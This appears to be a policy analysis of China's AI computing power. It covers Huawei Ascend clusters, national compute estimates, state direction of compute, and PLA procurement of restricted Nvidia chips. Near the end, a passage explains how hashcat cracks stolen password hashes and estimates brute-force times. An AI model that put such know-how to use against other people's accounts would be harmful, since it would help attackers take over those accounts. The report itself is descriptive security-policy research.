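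Nvidia's customers have to do less of this work themselves because Nvidia's programming tools, CUDA, are more mature than CANN, which Huawei released in 2018. Epoch AI attributes Nvidia's lead partly to years of feedback from leading laboratories, whose heavy use of the hardware exposes its weak points. Chinese laboratories could help Huawei in the same way, as in the Shenzhen work. But improvements made for one model may carry over only partly to the next, because many of the slow kernels were specific to DeepSeek's design.

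### Failures

When a chip fails during training, engineers replace it and restart the job from the last saved copy of the model. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) gives an average of 300 hours between hardware failures for Huawei systems with about 1,000 chips.

If chips fail independently, a cluster of 10,000 has a failure every 30 hours, or about 19 in the 24-day run above. If each failure takes two hours of repeated work and restarting, the developer loses 38 hours, which is tolerable. With 50,000 chips, there is a failure every six hours, and losing two hours each time would waste around a third of the run. Operators of very large clusters therefore have to save progress more often, keep spare chips ready and find faults quickly. The 300-hour figure covers only hardware, so software crashes would add to these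 losses.

Restarts also reduce utilisation on Nvidia chips. In the *Beam* training run, utilisation was 21%, or 18% when the slow period after each restart was included.

### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei cannot match Nvidia's individual chips, so it links more of its own through a fast network. CloudMatrix 384, its main 2025 system, joins 384 Ascend 910Cs. *StrataCL* (2026) describes 12 compute racks, each with four servers of eight chips. Epoch AI counts 16 racks, so the other four presumably hold network equipment.

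The system has three separate networks, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). The fastest links all 384 chips and their ordinary processors, and lets any chip send data to any other at 400 gigabytes a second, even when all of them are sending at once. A second connects the chips to other CloudMatrix systems, and a third connects the servers to the rest of the data centre.

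Each of the 72 chips in Nvidia's NVL72 rack has 900 gigabytes a second of bandwidth to the other chips in the rack. Each has only about 100 gigabytes a second to chips outside it, so Nvidia's customers rely on software to keep the heaviest traffic inside the rack. Huawei's equivalent network has less bandwidth per chip than Nvidia's in-rack network but connects more than five times as many chips.

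Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has a 16-bit peak of about 230 PFLOPS, or 0.6 PFLOPS a chip, against 162 PFLOPS for Nvidia's NVL72 with Blackwell chips. It also has 49 terabytes of fast memory against 14. The Huawei system therefore has better specifications than the Nvidia rack, but it uses 5.3 times as many chips to get 1.4 times the peak performance. It also needs many more switches and optical parts, which consume power and sometimes fail.

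### The Ascend 950 system

Huawei announced a much larger system for the end of 2026, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches connects eight groups. Each chip can send 1 terabyte a second into the network, but data bound for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not published the speeds between distant chips, which would show how much this matters.

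| System | Chips on the fast network | Link per chip | Full speed between any two chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | Yes | Shipping |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | Yes | More than 750 deployed |
| Huawei Ascend 950 system | 1,024 | 1.0 TB/s | Not published | In commercial use, according to Huawei |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD, full size | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | No | Announced for late 2026 |

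Huawei has shown and sold a smaller version. The system it prepared for a conference in Jinan in October had 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that Huawei Cloud planned to rent out 1,024-chip clusters in China from 30 September and abroad from 30 November. ChinaTechNews lists a 4-bit peak of 2 EFLOPS (2,000 PFLOPS) alongside the 8,192-chip design, but that figure fits the smaller system, since each Ascend 950 peaks at 2 PFLOPS at that precision. The 8,192-chip system would reach about 16 EFLOPS.

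The better version of the chip, the 950DT, has come into use slowly. In June a Huawei Cloud executive expected to deploy it in August, according to TrendForce (2026). The first cluster built on it began operating in mid-November in a southern coastal city and serves customers outside China. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) puts the project's cost at 1 billion yuan (about $150 million). At the autumn price of 250,000 yuan a chip, that would buy at most 4,000 chips, even if none of the money went to buildings or networking.

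Huawei's large networks suit mixture-of-experts models particularly well. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips gives each chip less to store. The messages between experts are tiny, so the number of messages a chip can handle matters more than the bandwidth of its links. The Shenzhen measurements support this, since traffic between experts took only 14.5% of communication time. The rest came from forms of communication that a bigger pod does not automatically speed up.

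*Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) describes Huawei's next, even larger plan, with pods of up to 4,096 Ascend 960s and clusters of up to 512,000 chips. A cluster of that size would need about a third as many chips as Huawei will probably make in 2026. The pod is much smaller than the 15,488-chip design Epoch AI lists for late 2027, perhaps because smaller pods are easier to build or sell.

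### Pre-training on Chinese chips

Chinese organisations have announced several models trained from scratch on domestic chips. China Telecom announced a model with 1 trillion parameters in 2024, according to Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains 1 Trillion-Parameter AI Model Using Domestic Chips*. China Telecom did not name the chip supplier, though it had earlier said it was using Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei followed in 2025 with Pangu Ultra MoE, which it compares to DeepSeek's R1. In January 2026 Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-Image and said it had trained the model entirely on Huawei chips, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* (2026). GLM-Image generates images, so it is weak evidence about whether Zhipu could train its best language models on Huawei chips.

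The strongest evidence comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that released a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 30 June 2026. *LongCat-2.0* describes training the model on more than 35 trillion tokens without ever having to return to an earlier saved copy because of a training problem. Meituan did all of the training on "AI ASIC superpods", its term for large linked systems of specialised AI chips. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls LongCat-2.0 the largest model yet to be fully trained on Chinese-made chips.

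The hardware used to train Meituan's model is less certain. Trivium China puts it at more than 50,000 accelerators, and TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* attributes that number to Meituan. But xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, finds neither the number nor the chip's name in the company's official material. Observers inferred from clues such as memory size that the chip was Huawei's Ascend 910C. If they are right, the chips may not be entirely Chinese-made, because Huawei built many 910Cs with logic dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

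Meituan's figures also allow a rough check on utilisation. LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion parameters for each token, so training on 35 trillion tokens needs about 10^25 operations, twice as many as in the worked example. At 0.8 PFLOPS and 30% utilisation, that would take about half a million chip-days. Meituan reports "millions of accelerator-days", and even two million would imply utilisation of only about 7%.

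The true figure may well be higher. The six-operations rule leaves out the extra computation needed to train on very long texts, which Meituan also did, and the chips may be slower than 0.8 PFLOPS. If Meituan counted the two halves of each 910C separately, the figure doubles to about 15%. Even so, the run probably took several times as many chips as a well-tuned one would have. A company with enough chips can accept this inefficiency. On Meituan's own tests, the model was capable, scoring 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, against 69.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

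Other attempts have failed. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Meituan's later success shows that such problems can be overcome. But Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it, and Alibaba's reported use of data centres in Southeast Asia to train its newest models is consistent with that preference.

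### Post-training and inference

Post-training is easier to do on Chinese chips than pre-training. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a team including Huawei had completed post-training of the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that the team updated all of the model's parameters, which takes much more memory and communication than adjusting a small part of the model.

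A technical report from the Loop Area Institute, one of the partners, describes how the team specialised the model in operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes. Training on a collection of technical documents and about 10,000 worked examples raised the model's average test score from 70.16% to 77.33%. This is a useful gain from a small amount of data, but it does not show that 1,000 Ascends, or even many more, could have trained V4-Pro from scratch. A security agency with a similar cluster and suitable examples could probably adapt an open-weight model of this size to cyber work in the same way.

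In November the institute extended the work to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), as *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes. Many AI developers now use this method to make their models better at programming.

Inference on Chinese chips is already routine. Huawei Cloud has sold access to models running on CloudMatrix 384 since at least 2025, as *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes. DeepSeek's V4 runs on the Ascend 950, and the model's release in April 2026 led ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba to approach Huawei about new orders, according to Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026).

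### DeepSeek's planned cluster

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. If each has half the computing power of an H100, together they would provide about 80,000 H100e, slightly less computing power than the 36,000 Nvidia chips that Aolani was installing for ByteDance in Malaysia.

The cluster is for inference. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has no current plans to train models on these chips, although Huawei designed the 950DT with training in mind. DeepSeek could still train on them later, since the chips can do both. For now, its choice suggests that one of China's best laboratories trusts Huawei's hardware more for running models than for training them.

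DeepSeek reportedly plans to order 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips for a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about one gigawatt that could start partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. Huawei may need more than a year to fill the order because it is short of memory and has other customers to serve, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026). DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan, and all the details come from anonymous sources.

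Assuming 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, the chips would draw 320 megawatts, which is only part of the site's power.

### Electricity and computing hubs

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and developers are using that advantage in Ulanqab. Data centres there pay 0.35 to 0.38 yuan (about 5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. Cold air helps cool the machines for about ten months a year, and engineers can reach the city from Beijing in two hours by train. In August 2026, five companies signed agreements for centres with a planned total of 6.3 gigawatts. By 12 October, the city's high-tech zone had 22 computing projects and nearly 30,000 workers on site, according to 凤凰网's *北方小城化身中国最热AI工地！近3万建设工人 Deepseek梁文锋在此砸下400亿* (2026).

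Because power is cheap, using less efficient chips adds little to the total cost, as long as the local grid can supply the extra power. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would cost about 40 billion yuan at the autumn price. The electricity to run them for a year at 320 megawatts would cost about 1 billion yuan, or 2.5% of that.

Power cannot make up for a shortage of chips, however. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the 6.3 gigawatts planned in this one city could run more than 3 million chips, twice as many as Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, is expected to produce in 2026. Developers may be preparing for later production or for foreign chips, but some of the capacity could go unused for years.

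State support makes training clusters easier to build, and planned capacity can exceed actual use. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) presents Ulanqab as proof of China's institutional strengths. The state-run newspaper reports that the energy company Envision opened a campus there in August with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, though only the first buildings may be operating. Announcements of power and investment are a poor guide to idle capacity because they don't include how many servers are installed or how heavily they are used.

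Provincial totals have a similar weakness. ChinaTechNews reports that Shandong, a large industrial province, has 20.4 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity. If that figure measures 16-bit speed, it equals about 25,000 of the chips in the worked example. But such totals add up the peak speeds of machines that may be in different cities and come from different makers.

Chips from different makers rarely work well on the same training run. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image model trained on 224 accelerators from Hygon, another Chinese chip company. The developers had to do substantial software work with engineers from Sugon, which supplied the machines, and this included patching basic operations. Kernels written for Huawei's Ascends would not run on the Hygon chips. A hub with 5,000 Ascends and 5,000 Hygon accelerators is therefore two clusters of 5,000 in practice. If each chip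 matched those in the worked example, either half would take 48 days to complete the same run.

Inference suffers much less from this mixture, because servers can work independently. Once engineers have adapted a model to both brands, a hub can use all of its chips at once.

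## How much compute China has and how much the state can direct

In early 2026 Chinese organisations had the use of about 2.8 million H100e, roughly a seventh of the world's AI computing power. ChinaTalk reached this total by adding up the four supply channels:

| Channel | Approximate H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,030,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
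| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Nearly two thirds of this computing power is physically in China. Huawei made more than three quarters of the domestic share, though many of its chips contain logic dies from Taiwan.

The bottom of the overall range is the sum of the four low ends, and the top is the sum of the four high ends. The four estimates are unlikely to all be that far off in the same direction. If their errors were independent, the range would be about 2.2 to 4.0 million. The wider range may still be fair, since ChinaTalk seems overconfident about rentals.

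Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gave a much lower figure for China's share, estimating that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It covered only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and left out smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's figures for the same chips come to about 1.16 million H100e, or 6% of a world total of 20 million, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate. Renting and smuggling account for most of the gap between 5% and 14%.

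### An estimate from demand

ChinaTalk also published a separate estimate based on how much computing power China's AI services need. It started with 237,000 H100e running at any moment to serve chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses. It assumed that 55% of the chips installed for this work are busy at a given time, and added 128,000 H100e for training. Finally, it assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are active, since others are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation:

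(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The estimate closely matches the supply-side total, but its last step appears to count idle time twice. If 20% is the share of all chips in use, only the number of chips in use should be divided by it. That number is about 271,000, with 237,000 for inference and about 34,000 for training. The training figure is ChinaTalk's annual training budget of 298 million H100e-hours spread over the year. Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure.

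The 20% is also a guess. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, and its estimate falls from 5.6 million to 1.9 million across that range. The demand-side estimate therefore adds little support to the chip count. Chinese officials report that 71.4% of rack capacity was in use in June 2026, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026), but this probably measures how many racks hold machines, not how heavily those machines are used.

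### The official figure

The Chinese government publishes a total for "intelligent computing", its term for computing capacity suited to AI. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from China's trade promotion council (CCPIT), puts the total at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025. Comparing this with H100e requires knowing the precision of the operations counted. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) gives the March 2026 total in 16-bit operations, while H100e uses 8-bit operations, which most AI chips perform about twice as fast.

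An H100 does just under 1 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision. If the December figure also counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk found inside China. Dividing it by the H100's 8-bit speed instead would give 800,000.

The two totals may not cover the same machines. The official one presumably leaves out chips rented abroad, and companies may not have declared smuggled ones. Older official figures are even harder to use. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gives 90 EFLOPS for the end of 2024 (one EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS), while Gu (2025), in *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*, gives 788 EFLOPS for six months later. Both numbers come from the industry ministry. China can hardly have installed eight times its existing capacity in half a year, so the ministry probably changed its measure.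 Counting 16-bit instead of 32-bit operations would make the figure for the same AI chips many times higher.

The official total has grown more steadily since then. It had reached 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026). That is equivalent to about 2.6 million H100s by the same conversion, a million more than nine months earlier. Huawei's expected output for the whole year is 880,000 H100e, so the rest would have to come from other Chinese chipmakers, smuggling and machines bought earlier.

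### Later estimates

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that China would have 4.6 million H100e by the end of the year and 8.8 million a year later if trends from before the November rental rule continued. A Korean report on the estimate, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026), gives the shares as 24% rented and 22% smuggled. Excluding the rented share leaves about 3.5 million H100e inside China. That is reasonably close to the official total, which would reach roughly 3 million by December if it grew as much in the fourth quarter as in the third.

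The institute expected China's rented compute to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100e during 2027. If the new rule ended all rentals and nothing replaced them, China would finish 2027 with 6 million H100e instead of 8.8 million. That would still be 30% more than the institute expected it to have at the end of 2026.

Smuggling estimates have risen too. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At around 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including the rest of the server and cooling, that is more than a million H100s, and newer chips would provide more computing power for the same electricity. The institute's 22% also comes to about a million H100 equivalents. Licensed sales added much less. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates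 that only about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China under the licences approved from December 2025.

### Who has the chips

Most of China's AI computing power serves commercial companies. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent run huge consumer services and rent the largest known clusters abroad. Companies also build the country's best-known models. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, discusses models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in his testimony to the House Select Committee (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026), and describes Chinese start-ups as short of both chips and capital. Even Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion over three years is small beside the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

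These chips are also weak and scattered. CSIS counted about 4.6 million AI accelerators in China at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. ChinaTalk's figures imply about 4.8 million in China, each equivalent on average to less than 0.4 of an H100. By June 2026 China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each. Cottier and Bye (2026) report in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that one of the largest, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect the campus to stay far behind until at least 2028.

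Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is nearly as much as ChinaTalk found in all of China.

Chip ownership can be hard to trace even within China, so if the government wanted to collect the country's scarce chips in one place, it would first have to find some of them. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites, an offshoot of an online alcohol retailer sold a set of banned Nvidia servers to a drone distributor, which rents them to Moonshot. Moonshot disputes the filings.

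### Directing commercial computing power

Beijing has the most control over the companies it owns. China Telecom has trained large models, and China Mobile, also state-owned, is building gigawatt-scale AI data centres, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The agency that supervises central state-owned companies was one of six that issued MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which set targets for 2023 to 2025. Planners have also steered construction towards eight national hubs, which held more than 80% of official capacity in March 2026.

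The government is connecting these hubs to a national platform that monitors computing power and can assign some of it to users. By March 2026 it had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS, or 73% of the official total. CCPIT reported that at the end of 2025 the platform could schedule only 110,000 PFLOPS for the economy, major scientific research and government services. This is about 110,000 H100e, or 7% of the official total at that date. It is the best public indication of how much computing power the state can direct in ordinary times, but it excludes machines that state bodies own and use themselves, and the capacity may not be available to the armed forces.

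Public money also gives Beijing influence over private companies. Chan describes government support for makers of chipmaking equipment and a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, which could be used for AI computing among other things. The government also influences which chips companies buy, for example by restricting imports of Nvidia's H20 and H200. Domestic products supplied 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia held at least 90% before 2023. American export controls caused much of that change, so Chinese guidance can explain only part of it.

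China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical help to the police and state security agencies, and the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian property in an emergency. A Chinese cloud company would therefore find it difficult to refuse an intelligence service's request for servers. There is no public information on how often agencies have used these laws to get computing power. The laws are of little use for chips rented in Malaysia, where a foreign owner can switch the machines off.

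Taking over a large commercial cluster would also harm the government's own interests. The company would have fewer chips to train its next model, which the armed forces and intelligence agencies may want to use, and to run the services that pay for its research. Buying a few servers avoids this problem.

### What the army buys from companies

China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to move useful technology from civilian companies and universities to the PLA, and to make the old state-owned arms companies compete for contracts. Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to defence policy. Officials now use the term less in public, but the goals have not changed.

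*Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines the results of military-civil fusion in AI using 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou found the awards with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. The contracts cover drones, translation, logistics, simulation and much else, so they measure the PLA's demand for AI in general rather than its purchases of chips.

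The awards went to 1,560 organisations. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that won at least two:

| Type of supplier | Value of contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

State-owned companies won 63% of the contract money. China Electronics Technology Group, a defence electronics conglomerate, led with 90 contracts. But companies reporting no state ownership made up 72% of the 338 suppliers and won 764 contracts, more than either other group. Two thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation.

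The study calls these newer companies nontraditional vendors. Calling them private would overstate their independence, because the researchers relied on what companies report about their own ownership and think many almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The researchers also can't tell whether military-civil fusion caused the mix of suppliers. Still, the study is good evidence that the PLA can buy AI products from a wide range of companies without taking control of them. Most of the newer suppliers are not under American sanctions, which makes it harder for a chip seller to recognise a military customer.

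The public contracts are a poor guide to total spending. Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 gave a price, and those totaled only $535.5 million over two years. The notices exclude classified purchases, and offensive cyber work is among the most likely to be classified.

### A small programme's share

Suppose a state agency wants to adapt an open-weight model to cyber operations and gets 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, about the number the Shenzhen team used to post-train DeepSeek's largest model. ChinaTalk counts 650,000 of these chips as 499,000 H100e, or about 0.77 each. The agency's share of the national total is therefore:

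1,000 × 0.77 ÷ 2.8 million = 0.0275%, or about 0.03%

Uncertainty about China's total compute makes little difference to the share, which is 0.04% if the country has 1.8 million H100e and 0.02% if it has 4.8 million. Even a hundred agencies with 1,000 chips each would use less than 3% of ChinaTalk's central estimate of the national total.

The national estimates would not reveal such a programme either. ChinaTalk assigns 45,000 H100e to surveillance, military-related AI and industrial systems together, but this is its least confident estimate, and a 2% error in it would exceed the programme's total compute.

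Cost is a minor obstacle. At the autumn 2026 price of about 110,000 yuan per chip, 1,000 chips would cost 110 million yuan ($16 million), excluding servers and networking. That is more than 60 times the average price in the PLA's published AI contracts, so buying them openly in a single purchase would attract attention. The eight chips for one server would cost about $130,000, roughly half the average contract, and would attract little attention.

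The agency would need months to train a large model from scratch on its hardware. DeepSeek reported that the main training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. With 770 H100e, the same run would take five months if the Ascends worked as efficiently. Training Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which needed about 10^25 operations, would take 1,000 Ascends around 16 months at 30% utilisation, and newer models would probably have overtaken it by then.

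The agency would need many thousands more chips to train a leading model in a couple of months, and would have to compete for them with China's largest technology companies. It can avoid that competition by downloading a model one of them has already trained.

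## What procurement records show about military and cyber units

A purchase of 1,000 chips would be too small to notice in the national totals, but it may appear in the PLA's procurement records. The PLA publishes notices for many of its unclassified purchases so that companies can bid, and some name the chip the buyer wants. These notices are good evidence that military units, including cyber units, kept requesting Nvidia's restricted chips after the American bans and that suppliers agreed to provide some of them, but they are poor evidence of how many chips arrived.

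### The WireScreen study

The largest study of chips in these notices is by WireScreen, an American company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Its analyst John Costello examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and found more than 540 that name an accelerator by model. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists buyers in the Cyberspace Force, the Rocket Force, the Air Force and several other parts of the PLA. The Cyberspace Force was the largest buyer of American AI technology among the service branches, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026).

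Four Nvidia chips appear most prominently in WireScreen's results:

| Chip | Records | American rules on sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | Legal until October 2023 |

These add up to 322, or about 60% of the records that name a chip. The other records don't necessarily involve restricted goods. CSET analysts estimated in 2023 that at least 27 Nvidia products needed no licence for sale in China, according to The Wire China, a magazine founded by WireScreen's chief executive, David Barboza.

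The number of records is a poor measure of the number of chips. One record can cover a single card or a whole cluster, and a buyer that finds no supplier and advertises again may be counted twice. The A100 count also includes notices from before the chip was restricted in October 2022. But some purchases of Nvidia chips are probably missing. WireScreen found that units often asked for them inside servers from Sugon or Inspur, Chinese brands that the army approves. A search for chip models will miss a notice that gives only the server's brand.

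Costello thinks the controls slowed the army for about a year. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, one of the Cyberspace Force's main research institutes, could not complete some of its purchases of American AI hardware and had to readvertise them in a different form. Military buyers then lowered some of their technical requirements and turned to new kinds of suppliers.

WireScreen traced 374 companies linked to these purchases. They range from large publicly traded firms to one-employee companies that exist only to bid for a single blacklisted buyer. Some food traders renamed themselves as chip distributors in a day. Others suddenly increased their registered capital, 64-fold in one pattern WireScreen describes, perhaps to look large enough to win a contract. Such companies cost little to replace if Washington blacklists them.

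### From tender to delivery

A tender, or request for proposals, shows that a unit wanted something and expected to pay for it, while an award shows that a supplier promised to provide it. Only later documents, such as a signed acceptance form or a payment record, can show that the goods arrived. The records in WireScreen's study include suppliers' agreements to deliver but do not document final delivery.

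The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, set out the usual steps in a small April 2026 tender, *比价文件* (2026). It wanted one portable server with a Chinese Phytium processor and the Chinese Kylin operating system. The winner would have 30 days to deliver it, and NUDT would pay within a month of inspecting it and receiving an invoice. The award therefore comes before delivery, and a supplier that can't find the parts isn't paid.

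Awards can also overstate the size of a purchase. In 2024, Digital China (神州数码), a large technology distributor, was selected to supply AI servers to the state-owned operator China Mobile. It told investors in *关于中标项目签订框架协议的公告* (2024) that the agreement covered 842 servers, but the actual number would depend on later orders. Even signed contracts can go undelivered. Chen, in *China's CNY3.69B compute contract canceled amid delivery doubts*, reports that the company Huatie ended a five-year, $518 million contract for rented AI computing after six months without any deliveries.

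Suppliers probably fulfil many of the contracts they win. Chinese law requires public procurement agencies to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner, though the army may not follow the same procedure. Military units would also be unlikely to keep awarding contracts for Nvidia chips for years if none ever arrived. Costello says the data show "directly and irrefutably" that American technology is equipping the Chinese military, but that claim is too strong because the records end before delivery. The Wire China, despite its connection to WireScreen, says only that the PLA sought the chips and that the records do not indicate whether the PLA received them.

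### The cyber units' purchases

In January 2024 a cyber unit based in Beijing asked for four servers with A100 chips. It required them to support hashcat, a widely used program for cracking passwords. (The Cyberspace Force dates from April 2024, so WireScreen presumably assigns earlier purchases to the force that each unit later joined.)

Computers usually store each password as a hash, a scrambled version that nobody can directly reverse. Someone who has stolen a hash can use hashcat to guess a password, scramble it in the same way and compare the results. AI chips and gaming cards can test many guesses at once. An eight-character password drawn from the 95 ordinary keyboard characters has 95^8, or about 6.6 × 10^15, possibilities. A machine making a trillion guesses a second could try them all in under two hours, but a random twelve-character password would take up to 17,000 years. That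 speed is possible only against old, fast hashing methods, and modern ones are deliberately much slower.

Hashcat does not use AI. Investigators use it to recover data from seized computers, and security staff use it to find weak passwords on their own networks. A military cyber unit could also use it to break into other people's accounts, which Costello considers the most likely purpose. He says the unit might also have trained an AI system to hack. The tender contains less evidence for this, but hashcat can run on fast gaming cards and does not need the large memory that makes an A100 useful for AI, so the unit may well have wanted servers that could do both.

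Another cyber unit bought A100 and A800 chips in 2023, in the same series of purchases as security equipment from Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Juniper. WireScreen considers the purchases consistent with building a single test range for offensive cyber operations. These companies' products protect many Western networks, and an attacker who owns the same equipment can look for flaws and rehearse a break-in without alerting anyone. The unit might also have bought the equipment to protect its own network, but that seems less likely because the PLA has good reasons not to trust American firewalls.

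Separate research by Recorded Future, a security company, also fits WireScreen's explanation. It found that PLA units repeatedly tried to buy foreign antivirus software and Cisco equipment, according to a summary in AI Directory's *Report PLA sought restricted US cybersecurity network gear*. An attacker could use the antivirus software to check whether it detects a new hacking tool. The purpose of the AI chips is less certain. The unit bought them in the same series of purchases as the firewalls, but that doesn't prove that it installed them together or used the chips to run or train an AI model.

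Two purchases from 2022 provide less evidence about hacking. A signals intelligence unit in Nanjing included four Nvidia workstations in a building contract worth 2.56 million yuan ($354,000). In Guangdong, another cyber unit chose Sitonholy to supply data-processing accelerators for 780,000 yuan. Sitonholy was then an "elite partner" of Nvidia, which says it has not done business with the company for several years. In 2024 the US Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation. The sanction is independent evidence that Sitonholy was obtaining such goods, but it does not confirm that the company delivered the accelerators to the Guangdong unit.

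### What the PLA wants from AI models

CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to study what the PLA wants to do with AI. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. None was for a major weapons system.

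For the same two years, McFaul and colleagues found only 2,857 AI-related awards. The two studies may use different definitions of "AI-related", and the army may leave some awards unpublished. Still, requests outnumbered awards by more than three to one, so a request alone is weak evidence that the army bought anything.

The request most relevant to cyber operations came from a military unit in Anhui Province in March 2025. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a tender for a cyber range, or practice network, that had to work with DeepSeek and other large models and include functions for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The unit called it a system for generating professional cybersecurity capability, so it probably wanted to train people, perhaps with a model playing the attacker. A model that can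 attack a practice network could later help in a real operation. But the tender doesn't show that a supplier built the range or that a model performed well on it.

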